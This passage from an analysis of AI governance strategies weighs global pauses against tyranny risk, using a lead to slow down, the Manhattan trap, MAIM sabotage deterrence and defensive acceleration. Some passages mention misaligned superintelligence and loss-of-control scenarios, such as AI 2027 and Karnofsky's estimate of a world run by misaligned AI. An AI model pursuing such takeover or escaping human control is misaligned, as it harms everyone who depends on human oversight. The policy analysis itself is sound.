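Thiel's description would fit a world where anyone could build a dangerous model on a laptop. Supporters of a halt answer that today's frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, so the controls need not apply to ordinary people. In Alexander's account, the debaters agreed that a successful pause would ban only frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and that smaller models would still be allowed, perhaps with a regulator's approval. Even Gerald Monroe, who argued against a pause in the comments under Belrose's post, thought governments could register and audit large clusters of chips while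 barely slowing research.

This reply is good for the rules on chips but weaker for the rules on research. MIRI's monitoring would cover only clusters far larger than anything a household owns. Its research rules would heavily restrict a few thousand specialists, and decisions about which papers were too dangerous to publish would affect many more people. That would be a real loss of liberty, though some way short of a police state. The reply about chips also gets weaker over time, because training a given model takes fewer of them.

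### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known reason for accepting surveillance on this scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

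The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake;
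- people and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade.

His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people today. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal, so the state would have to catch each of these people beforehand.

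Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings and alerts officers, who can send police or a drone. A country that refused to take part because it valued privacy would endanger everyone else, so other states would have grounds to object.

Other vulnerabilities call for different remedies.

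| What goes wrong | Example | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology causes a disaster that its makers did not foresee | An experiment with a hidden danger | Caution by whoever gets there first, if reckless rivals don't follow |
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| A few powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Weapons that make it safe to strike first | Strong global governance |
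| Very many people each gain a little by doing something ruinous in total | A much worse version of global warming | Strong global governance, sometimes with closer policing |

As long as dangerous AI still requires a large data centre, it mostly resembles an unforeseen disaster or a contest between a few powerful states. Watching every citizen would do little to prevent either. Bostrom himself points out that a state with perfect control inside its borders can still choose to act dangerously, and that stronger social control may even have made past wars worse. If training became cheap enough for anyone, AI would be more like easy nukes. Barnett's figures on falling costs support the view that the world is moving in that direction.

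Thiel overstates Bostrom's position by treating him as an advocate of world government. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He says it gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes the same complaint about a different critic, and adds that vaccines or protective equipment could contain some biological black balls without mass surveillance.

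*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first objection does little to weaken Bostrom's case, which already assumes that such people are very rare. The second is more interesting, but to stop advancing a profitable technology everywhere, people would need much the same worldwide agreement that a halt on AI requires.

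### Would the powers outlast the danger?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government would remove the main thing that has kept totalitarian states from lasting. In a post on Econlib (2005), he wrote that such a regime survives only if it can find loyal successors. If it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals.

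Others worry that people would be unable to leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. Thiel compares a world state to "East Germany with no escape". Bostrom similarly fears that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

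Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could switch on. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He thinks carefully building the system in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if the alternative is a worse system built in a panic.

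One commenter on Barnett's post replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, told Belrose that critics of nuclear arms control had issued the same warning, but that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a government like the one in *1984*.

Manheim's precedent is strong evidence that inspecting dangerous facilities doesn't by itself lead to tyranny. It is weaker evidence about a ban on research, which the nuclear treaties never attempted. Barnett replied to the commenter that about 26% of people already live under closed autocracies, so the danger is not far-fetched. Those people would have little say over whether their government chose surveillance over AI, and their governments might welcome a treaty that gave them a respectable reason to monitor scientists.

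Fear could also change what free countries accept. In a 2008 chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that "moderation and inaction are underrated" and warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government. Thiel's central argument is that nobody wants a surveillance state for its own sake, but people who are frightened enough may accept one in exchange for safety. Bostrom likewise thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The prediction that states would abandon a pause rather than accept such measures is therefore least reliable after a frightening accident, which is also when MIRI thinks a treaty would be most likely.

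Thiel puts the argument in religious terms. In the 2024 interview he speculated that the Antichrist would come to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time". *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who rises to power by promising safety. In this account, AI safety campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky are unwittingly helping to build the institutions the Antichrist would need, including worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums.

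Lichtenberg objects that the portrait fits almost everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, and that it leaves no room to discuss any form of AI regulation in good faith. Thiel's interests don't make him wrong about unchecked power, but his reason for fearing a world state more than AI is weak. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry more about a world state because hardly anyone does, but a danger isn't more likely just because few people worry about it.

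### Tyranny without a halt

Some researchers on catastrophic risks count permanent tyranny among the worst possible outcomes. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in *Stable totalitarianism* that it could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would suffer with little hope of change. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would lead to such a government.

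A halt is only one route to such a regime. 80,000 Hours considers advanced AI important to most, and possibly all, of the plausible routes. Past tyrannies have fallen to foreign rivals, to resistance at home or to a failed succession. A ruler with the best AI could use better weapons to defeat rivals and automated surveillance to find dissidents. After the ruler's death, an AI system in charge of the army and the police could keep pursuing the ruler's goals.

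In 2005, Caplan named two great dangers. The political one was any movement towards world government, and the technological one was anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession. Advanced AI could be such a technology, so part of his argument could also support a halt.

Barnett accepts that there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it enables totalitarianism, but says it would be self-defeating to build one totalitarian state to prevent another. He's right about a halt that needs a police state. But if inspectors could enforce a halt by watching data centres, the halt might protect liberty more than threaten it.

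### Belrose's numbers

In a reply to Manheim on 21 September 2023, Belrose roughly estimated the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to establish a global pause worked. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at 1–2%.

Let *a* be the chance that campaigners achieve an enforced pause, *t* the chance of tyranny if they do, and *m* the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI without a pause. Assume for now that a pause would remove the whole risk of catastrophe, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The campaign then adds *a* × *t* to the risk of tyranny and takes *a* × *m* off the risk of catastrophe. At the midpoints of Belrose's ranges, the ratio is

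(*a* × *t*) / (*a* × *m*) = *t* / *m* = 35% / 1.5% ≈ 23.

If a failed campaign changes neither risk, the chance of achieving a pause does not affect the ratio of tyranny risk added to catastrophe risk removed. At a 5% chance, the campaign adds 1.75 percentage points of tyranny risk and removes 0.075 points of catastrophe risk. At a 50% chance, both figures are ten times larger and the ratio is still about 23 to 1.

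The assumption that a pause would remove all the risk is generous to its supporters. On the other side, Belrose's sum leaves out the tyranny that AI might bring without a pause. A fairer test is that a pause comes out ahead if

catastrophe risk removed > tyranny risk added.

The next table uses other estimates. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if developers built advanced AI soon on roughly the path they were then following. The tyranny figures of 1% and 5% are only illustrations.

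| Estimates | Catastrophe risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's midpoints | 1.5 points | 35 points | 23 to 1 against a pause |
| Belrose's figures most favourable to a pause | 2 | 30 | 15 to 1 against |
| Belrose's figures least favourable to a pause | 1 | 40 | 40 to 1 against |
| Karnofsky's lowest, Belrose's tyranny midpoint | 10 | 35 | 3.5 to 1 against |
| Karnofsky's highest, Belrose's tyranny midpoint | 90 | 35 | 2.6 to 1 in favour |
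| Belrose's catastrophe midpoint, low tyranny risk | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 in favour |
| Karnofsky's lowest, modest tyranny risk | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 in favour |

A change to only one estimate must be large to reverse the result. If the tyranny risk stays at 35%, a pause must reduce catastrophe risk by more than 35 percentage points. If the catastrophe risk stays at 1.5%, the tyranny risk must fall below 1.5%. Moderate changes to both estimates also reverse the result, as the last row shows.

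A high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't by itself justify a treaty. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% but expects a treaty, with all its gaps, to reduce it only to 50%. Belrose's 35 points of added tyranny risk would still outweigh that ten-point gain. But if the same person also thought that an AI race had a 30% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, which a treaty would prevent, the treaty would add only five points of tyranny risk, less than the ten points of catastrophe risk it would remove.

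Caplan's 5% and the estimate by 80,000 Hours of under 1% over roughly the next century are estimates of tyranny by any route, whether or not anyone enforces a pause. They therefore can't replace Belrose's 35%, which assumes an enforced pause, though they could be consistent with it. For example, a 5% overall chance of tyranny is compatible with a 35% chance under an enforced pause if the chance of such a pause is no more than about 14%.

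Manheim complained that Belrose's condition, that the efforts "work", was much too vague. It could mean either a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose replied that she gave the ordinary treaty some chance but thought a pause would very likely need global governance, which accounted for most of her estimate of the risk of tyranny.

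Her 35% is therefore an average over very different kinds of enforcement. For example, it could combine a 90% chance of needing a world body that leads to tyranny 38% of the time with a 10% chance that a treaty with a 5% tyranny risk is enough. Someone who expected an ordinary treaty to work should use the 5%, which is low enough to favour a pause even with Karnofsky's lowest figure.

Belrose's estimates were rough guesses made in a comment thread three years ago, when GPT-4 was the leading model. She argued that developers could already align it fairly well. Anyone repeating the calculation today should reconsider the 1–2% figure in light of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and should also consider what AI can now do for a government that wants to monitor its citizens.

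### Can a plan be both impossible and dangerous?

Belrose also thinks a global pause is very unlikely, and she added a note to her post stressing that either this or the danger to freedom would be enough reason for her to oppose one. The two claims are consistent, since a pause could be unlikely and still be dangerous if it happened.

Whether a global halt is possible and whether it would endanger freedom are separate questions, so evidence on one need not settle the other. If the United States and China agreed at a summit to stop, that would refute the claim that a halt is impossible, but it might make the fear of tyranny more pressing. Strong privacy protections would ease that fear without necessarily giving either government a reason to sign.

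The less likely an enforced pause is, the less a campaign for one adds to the risk of tyranny. If the chance of such a pause is only 1%, campaigning for it adds about a third of a percentage point to that risk on Belrose's figures. A critic who is nearly certain that the campaign will fail should therefore worry mostly about the damage from failure. Belrose's argument about that damage is a serious objection to a partial pause, but it doesn't concern world tyranny. She expects a pause in only some countries to drive research underground or to places with looser rules while chips keep improving, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends.

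Manheim answered that nobody was proposing a pause in a few countries followed by the removal of all limits. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute immediately and to work towards an international agreement. He also said he couldn't think of many treaties that had backfired, although most achieve less than their authors hoped.

Monroe challenged Manheim to name any powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning. Neither ban required mass surveillance. Both technologies were much easier to give up than AI would be, which helps explain why light enforcement was enough.

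The critics' claims that a halt is unlikely and that it would be dangerous both depend on how tempting it is to defect. If one country can gain enormously by continuing alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a halt is hard to agree on and takes harsh powers to maintain. A halt is easier to agree on and needs less force if leaders believe that winning the race would probably kill them too. The situation is then a stag hunt, in which each side mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping its word.

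### Is light enforcement strong enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone yields 5, so a cheat gains 1. Cheating stops being tempting when the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty is more than 1. The penalty must therefore be above 4 if inspectors catch one breach in four, but only above 1.25 if they catch four in five. A plan can make up for less surveillance with harsher penalties, but only up to a point. No treaty can impose a very large penalty on a nuclear power, so an agreement with light inspections would leave the strongest states the most tempted to cheat.

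The cheat most likely to matter in the next few years is a government or a large company with its own data centre. Inspectors would find it by watching chips, power supplies and a small number of staff, so for a halt of a year or two at the frontier, the most useful measures also spare ordinary people's freedom. These measures could miss a secret government project, but more surveillance of ordinary people, such as neck cameras, wouldn't solve that problem, because the same government would run it.

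A halt of several decades is different because, as training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, a step Scher and colleagues reject. Light enforcement would then fail against small groups as well as secretive states, and someone would have to choose between giving up the halt and tightening control. Barnett's fear of a police state is most reasonable at that point, though he concedes he would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

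*Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes slowing AI from a long moratorium for a related reason: governments can slow development through ordinary regulation and economic measures without a worldwide consensus, while a moratorium would require unprecedented cooperation. A slowdown could also work with powers that expire on a fixed date unless each member's legislature renews them, and with a ban on inspectors entering homes. Germany's three-month suspension shows that governments can extend such dates, but a public vote on each renewal would at least make them defend the extension. These limits would suit a plan that needs a few years for safety research. But MIRI thinks the research could take decades, and over that time its draft would depend increasingly on controlling what scientists may study and publish.

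## Plans that rely on a lead or a threat

A worldwide halt needs the consent of almost every capable state. Two other plans are meant to need far less. In one, a country or company gets ahead of its rivals and then uses that lead to work on safety. In the other, states keep one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

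Leopold Aschenbrenner, who dismissed treaties as fanciful, made the best-known case for a US lead in *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected human-level AI to speed up research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. He thought these systems would be militarily decisive, and that a Chinese victory might produce a lasting totalitarian world regime. He wanted the United States to win with time to spare, because he thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety and a lead of only a month or two would be much more dangerous.

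*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes Aschenbrenner's view that the United States could use part of its lead to do extra alignment work at the critical moment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. His plan therefore postpones the agreement with China until China has little choice but to accept.

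*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI progressing from early agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. In an alternate ending, developers slow down. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, this ending has governments intervening, international agreements limiting development, and developers keeping their systems interpretable. The American government also gives the leading company most of the trailing companies' computing power, which lengthens its lead. Even in this version, the slowdown requires a government that can overrule companies at home and, at the end, a bargain with China.

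Kokotajlo presents the scenario as one of many possible futures. By July 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, was recommending something closer to a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Larsen and colleagues wanted the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that might stretch development over about a decade.

A "surgical pause" is a more modest way to use a lead. According to Astral Codex Ten, its supporters would wait to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. They would resume just before a rival caught up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last slightly less than two years.

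In principle, one leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone, and Anthropic's promise to delay certain models while it has a significant lead is a narrow version of this. But nobody knows exactly where the danger begins or how far behind the rivals are. Supporters suggest being very cautious about both, which in practice means stopping earlier and resuming sooner than would be ideal.

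### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader is *L* months of progress ahead, measured at its own normal speed. It slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while its rival advances at speed *r*, where 1 is the leader's normal speed. The gap shrinks by *r* − *s* each month, so the lead lasts

*L* / (*r* − *s*) months.

In that time the leader falls (1 − *s*) × *L* / (*r* − *s*) months behind where it would otherwise have been. The table shows this delay for a six-month lead.

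| Leader's speed | Equally fast rival (*r* = 1) | Slower rival (*r* = 0.8) | Rival catching up at double speed (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Lasts 6 months, buys 6 | Lasts 7.5, buys 7.5 | Lasts 3, buys 3 |
| Half speed | Lasts 12 months, buys 6 | Lasts 20, buys 10 | Lasts 4, buys 2 |
| Four-fifths speed | Lasts 30 months, buys 6 | Never runs out | Lasts 5, buys 1 |

If a rival is equally fast, every option delays the leader by the same six months. A gentle slowdown lasts two and a half years but adds no further delay, because the leader makes 24 months of progress in that time.

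The two approaches differ in when the extra time comes. Suppose the danger is concentrated in the last six months of progress before superintelligence. At four-fifths speed, that stretch takes 7.5 months, so only a month and a half of the delay comes when researchers most need it. At half speed, it takes 12 months, so the whole six-month delay comes during that stretch. This is the argument for a surgical pause, provided the leader can tell when the stretch has begun.

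The last column shows the effect of copying. A rival that repeats published work, or learns from the leader's released products, may close a gap faster than the leader opened it. In that case, a full stop is the best use of a lead, though it still gains only three months. Against a slower rival, a gentle slowdown gains more time than a stop.

Theft is worse, because it removes months from the lead all at once. If a rival steals a model that the leader finished two months ago, the lead shrinks to about two months. The summary of Aschenbrenner's essay warns that safety work in the United States would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights. But as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the thief might lack the chips to make full use of the weights, so theft need not close the gap completely.

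Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind in April 2025, and Scher and colleagues used a similar figure that year. The near-tie in chatbot votes in early 2026 is weaker evidence of the gap, and companies may be holding back stronger models. If the real gap is now three months, every figure in the table halves. Even six months is well below the one or two years that Aschenbrenner wanted.

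### Labs at home and allies abroad

The nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. If that rival is two months behind, the leader can pause for only two months before losing first place, however far behind China is. Amodei accepts that the size of a lead limits how much a developer can slow down. To use the country's six-month lead over China, the American frontier developers would have to slow down together, which would require either a government order or legal protection they lack.

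Astral Codex Ten notes that a partial arrangement, such as a pause without enforcement, could also give careless companies the lead, because the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to observe it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who took part in the 2023 debate, adds that the US government might see China catching up and end a pause early, and the progress the pause had held back would then arrive at the worst moment.

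Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing the rival. In the table, if China's speed falls from 1 to 0.8, a half-speed slowdown can last 20 months instead of 12, and the delay it produces rises from 6 months to 10. But the United States can't do this alone, since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. If either government let its companies sell freely, China's speed would recover. The controls therefore depend on allies giving up sales for years, perhaps while American companies earn money from the same technology.

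Washington has not applied the policy consistently. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of chip controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists looser controls and commercial deals among the ways events have departed from his forecasts. But Washington tightened the controls in November 2026. Controls that change this often are a poor basis for a slowdown lasting a year or more.

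The leader may also choose not to use its lead to slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed an American government that cared about a safety regime, while the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for alignment. A company has its own reasons to wait a little longer before slowing down. If the leader never slows down, its lead does not improve safety, and the race to gain that lead may have made everyone else less careful.

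### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of a race to superintelligence generally believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both beliefs for the sake of argument and concludes that a race would defeat its own purpose.

If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a close race, which would leave the United States without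 the spare months it was supposed to use for safety work.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. China keeps pace if it can steal the work, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to attack. Extreme secrecy might also drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the project in a few guarded sites would make it easier to destroy.

Even if the United States finishes the project without a war, an advance fast enough to leave every other military behind would give researchers very little time to learn how to control the AI. If they did control it, a company, a project leader or a few officials would have power over the rest of the country as well as over its enemies, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

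The argument works best against people who hold both starting beliefs. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but gradual advantage can reject the first belief and avoid much of the trap. Katzke and Futerman also say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Racing would be rational in some cases. For example, the United States might see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government, with the same fears, should hold back. Trust in China's restraint, or evidence of it, would affect this decision more than any change in values.

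The paper's payoff table, read in the usual order, gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The text requires these two numbers to be swapped. Mutual restraint is then worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will, whereas the threshold in the stag hunt used earlier was two-thirds. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how optimistic one becomes about cooperation after assuming that winning a race is worth almost nothing.

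### Would a Chinese lead be decisive?

The urgency of staying ahead comes largely from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because AI may keep advancing in steps that rivals can match, the follower may steal the leader's models, and a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its weapons to strike back. Delaney adds that an attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads, and that a few would deter most governments.

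Michael Mazarr, a specialist in deterrence at the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that many gains would take years to matter, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. On this view, there would be no single moment when either China or the United States could impose its will.

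It is also unclear whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race. They warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the story. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise treat an all-out race in hopes of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a serious danger in itself to American security.

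The best reply is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research, can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, and evidence from 2026 gives it some support. OpenAI's pretraining loss now falls so much faster that, by this measure, a three-month lead is as large as a 21-month lead used to be. But pretraining loss doesn't measure military power, and so far several American developers have sped up together.

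There is little support for racing first and being careful later, whether or not a lead is decisive. A decisive lead would give rivals of the United States the motive to attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. If a lead is not decisive, the United States can give up all of it, and perhaps fall slightly behind for a while, without serious harm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes that motive to attack the centre of its strategy. It argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and the fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM),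 after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, so that a rival had chances to back down:

1. covert interference with training runs;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on data centres and their power supply;
4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

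Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because frontier data centres are huge and hot, developers' security is weak, and chip supply is easy to disrupt. They want governments to discuss where the limits are, avoid fortifying projects in ways that look like preparation for a dash, and move gradually towards inspections. MAIM would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years until states could build something more stable.

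Wildeford and Delaney compared this with nuclear deterrence and found most of the stabilising features missing.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| Can the other side see it? | Yes, in time to respond | It may see the buildings but misjudge the models |
| What the threat is | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
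| What carrying it out achieves | Near-certain devastation | Probably a delay, of unknown length |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics have judged MAIM by the wrong standard, because it does not depend on retaliation and so it does not matter whether a victim could strike back or identify the saboteur. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a fair answer to some of the objections, but it makes the analogy with Cold War deterrence much less appealing. Mazarr points out that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

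### What counts as crossing the line?

The clearest line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research with no human help. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people. But AI's share of the work can grow a little each month, so a state could advance by steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

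A foreign government would also have to detect the change from outside. If METR could not answer the question from inside Anthropic, a spy with a few stolen documents probably could not either.

David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

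Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have hinted that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and nobody has tested that threat. Governments can keep talking about what worries them, and a small act of sabotage can also serve as a warning. Delaney similarly says that Russia does not know exactly what a drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that the uncertainty still restrains it.

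These examples are weaker than they look, because vague threats work less well when the threatened party can't tell how close it is to triggering them. A state knows when it is attacking a power grid or flying a drone over a border, but a developer that gradually automates its research might not know it had crossed a rival's line until the sabotage began.

Abecassis would put the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Crossing that line would be much easier to detect and would leave more time to respond. But the line would also restrict ordinary AI, and two states that both accepted it would have agreed on most of a compute treaty.

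### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected to MAIM on the grounds that, if sabotage only destroys the project, a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being sabotaged. A determined state may as well continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state, the money it wasted on a failed attempt would cost it 2, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth

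10(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 10 − 12*q*.

Saboteurs deter the race only if they succeed more than 83% of the time. If they also threaten a wider punishment worth 20 whenever they catch and stop the project, the required success rate falls to about 31%. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift from sabotage towards punishment, which is much more likely to start a war.

An 83% success rate looks hard to reach. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises where the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI development slowed but never stopped. The exercises had few players, so their results are only suggestive. Mazarr doubts that either country could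 destroy hundreds of sites in the other without nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that sabotage could usefully slow AI development but would not stop it permanently. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop every project. A state that kept going would have to divert money and effort into protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about that, but a public doctrine of sabotage could still add to the danger if it led nervous governments to act earlier and on poorer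 evidence. Wildeford and Delaney add that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even the milder forms of sabotage may not be safe.

Delaney has put rough odds on the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

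0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

as the chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months. That is roughly the delay that a six-month lead would buy without any sabotage. The three estimates are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

### Agreement to stay vulnerable

MAIM can begin without a signed agreement, but it works badly if rivals don't cooperate. They need roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack, and each must believe that it won't be attacked if it stops. Each government must also be able to stop its own companies, or warning it achieves nothing. The incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026 could carry such warnings, but the two governments have not published a shared red line for AI research.

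Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because Russia has little hope of catching up. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that motive, and might strengthen it if the two countries slowed down while staying far ahead.

MAIM also conflicts with the plan to build a lead. A country that wants to keep its lead should protect its models from every foreign spy and make its data centres hard to attack, but if it wants mutual deterrence, it should let its rivals see its projects and leave them open to disruption. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore stop short of the highest level of security and build data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military sites, where an attack would kill fewer people.

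A government could try to do some of both by guarding the weights closely while leaving buildings and power lines exposed. A rival could then stop a project without stealing it. But few governments would deliberately leave some of their country's most valuable industrial sites open to attack unless they were sure the other side had done the same.

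## Plans that spread power and build defences

Plans to win an AI race or halt development worldwide require trusting whoever wins the race or enforces the halt. Some writers would rather trust neither, and want many people and institutions to build defences so that society can withstand dangerous AI whoever develops it. These defensive plans need less agreement between rival powers than a treaty does, but they need far more people to act.

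### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed the best-known plan of this kind in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He was responding to "effective accelerationists", who want technology in general to advance as fast as possible. He shares much of their enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. He calls this d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised and differential.

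Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives examples from four areas.

| Area | Technologies to speed up |
|---|---|
| Physical | Solar power and batteries |
| Biological | Air filters, monitoring of wastewater, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Software with mathematical proofs of correctness, secure hardware |
| Information | Community Notes (crowd-written fact checks on social media), prediction markets |

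*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) summarises the idea as a preference for technology that a small group can deploy over technology that needs a big one, and for defence over attack. Buterin thinks each preference supports the other. When attack is easy, people live under constant threat until somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently, whereas easy defence lets free communities survive without a protector. He also thinks central authorities can themselves be a danger, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

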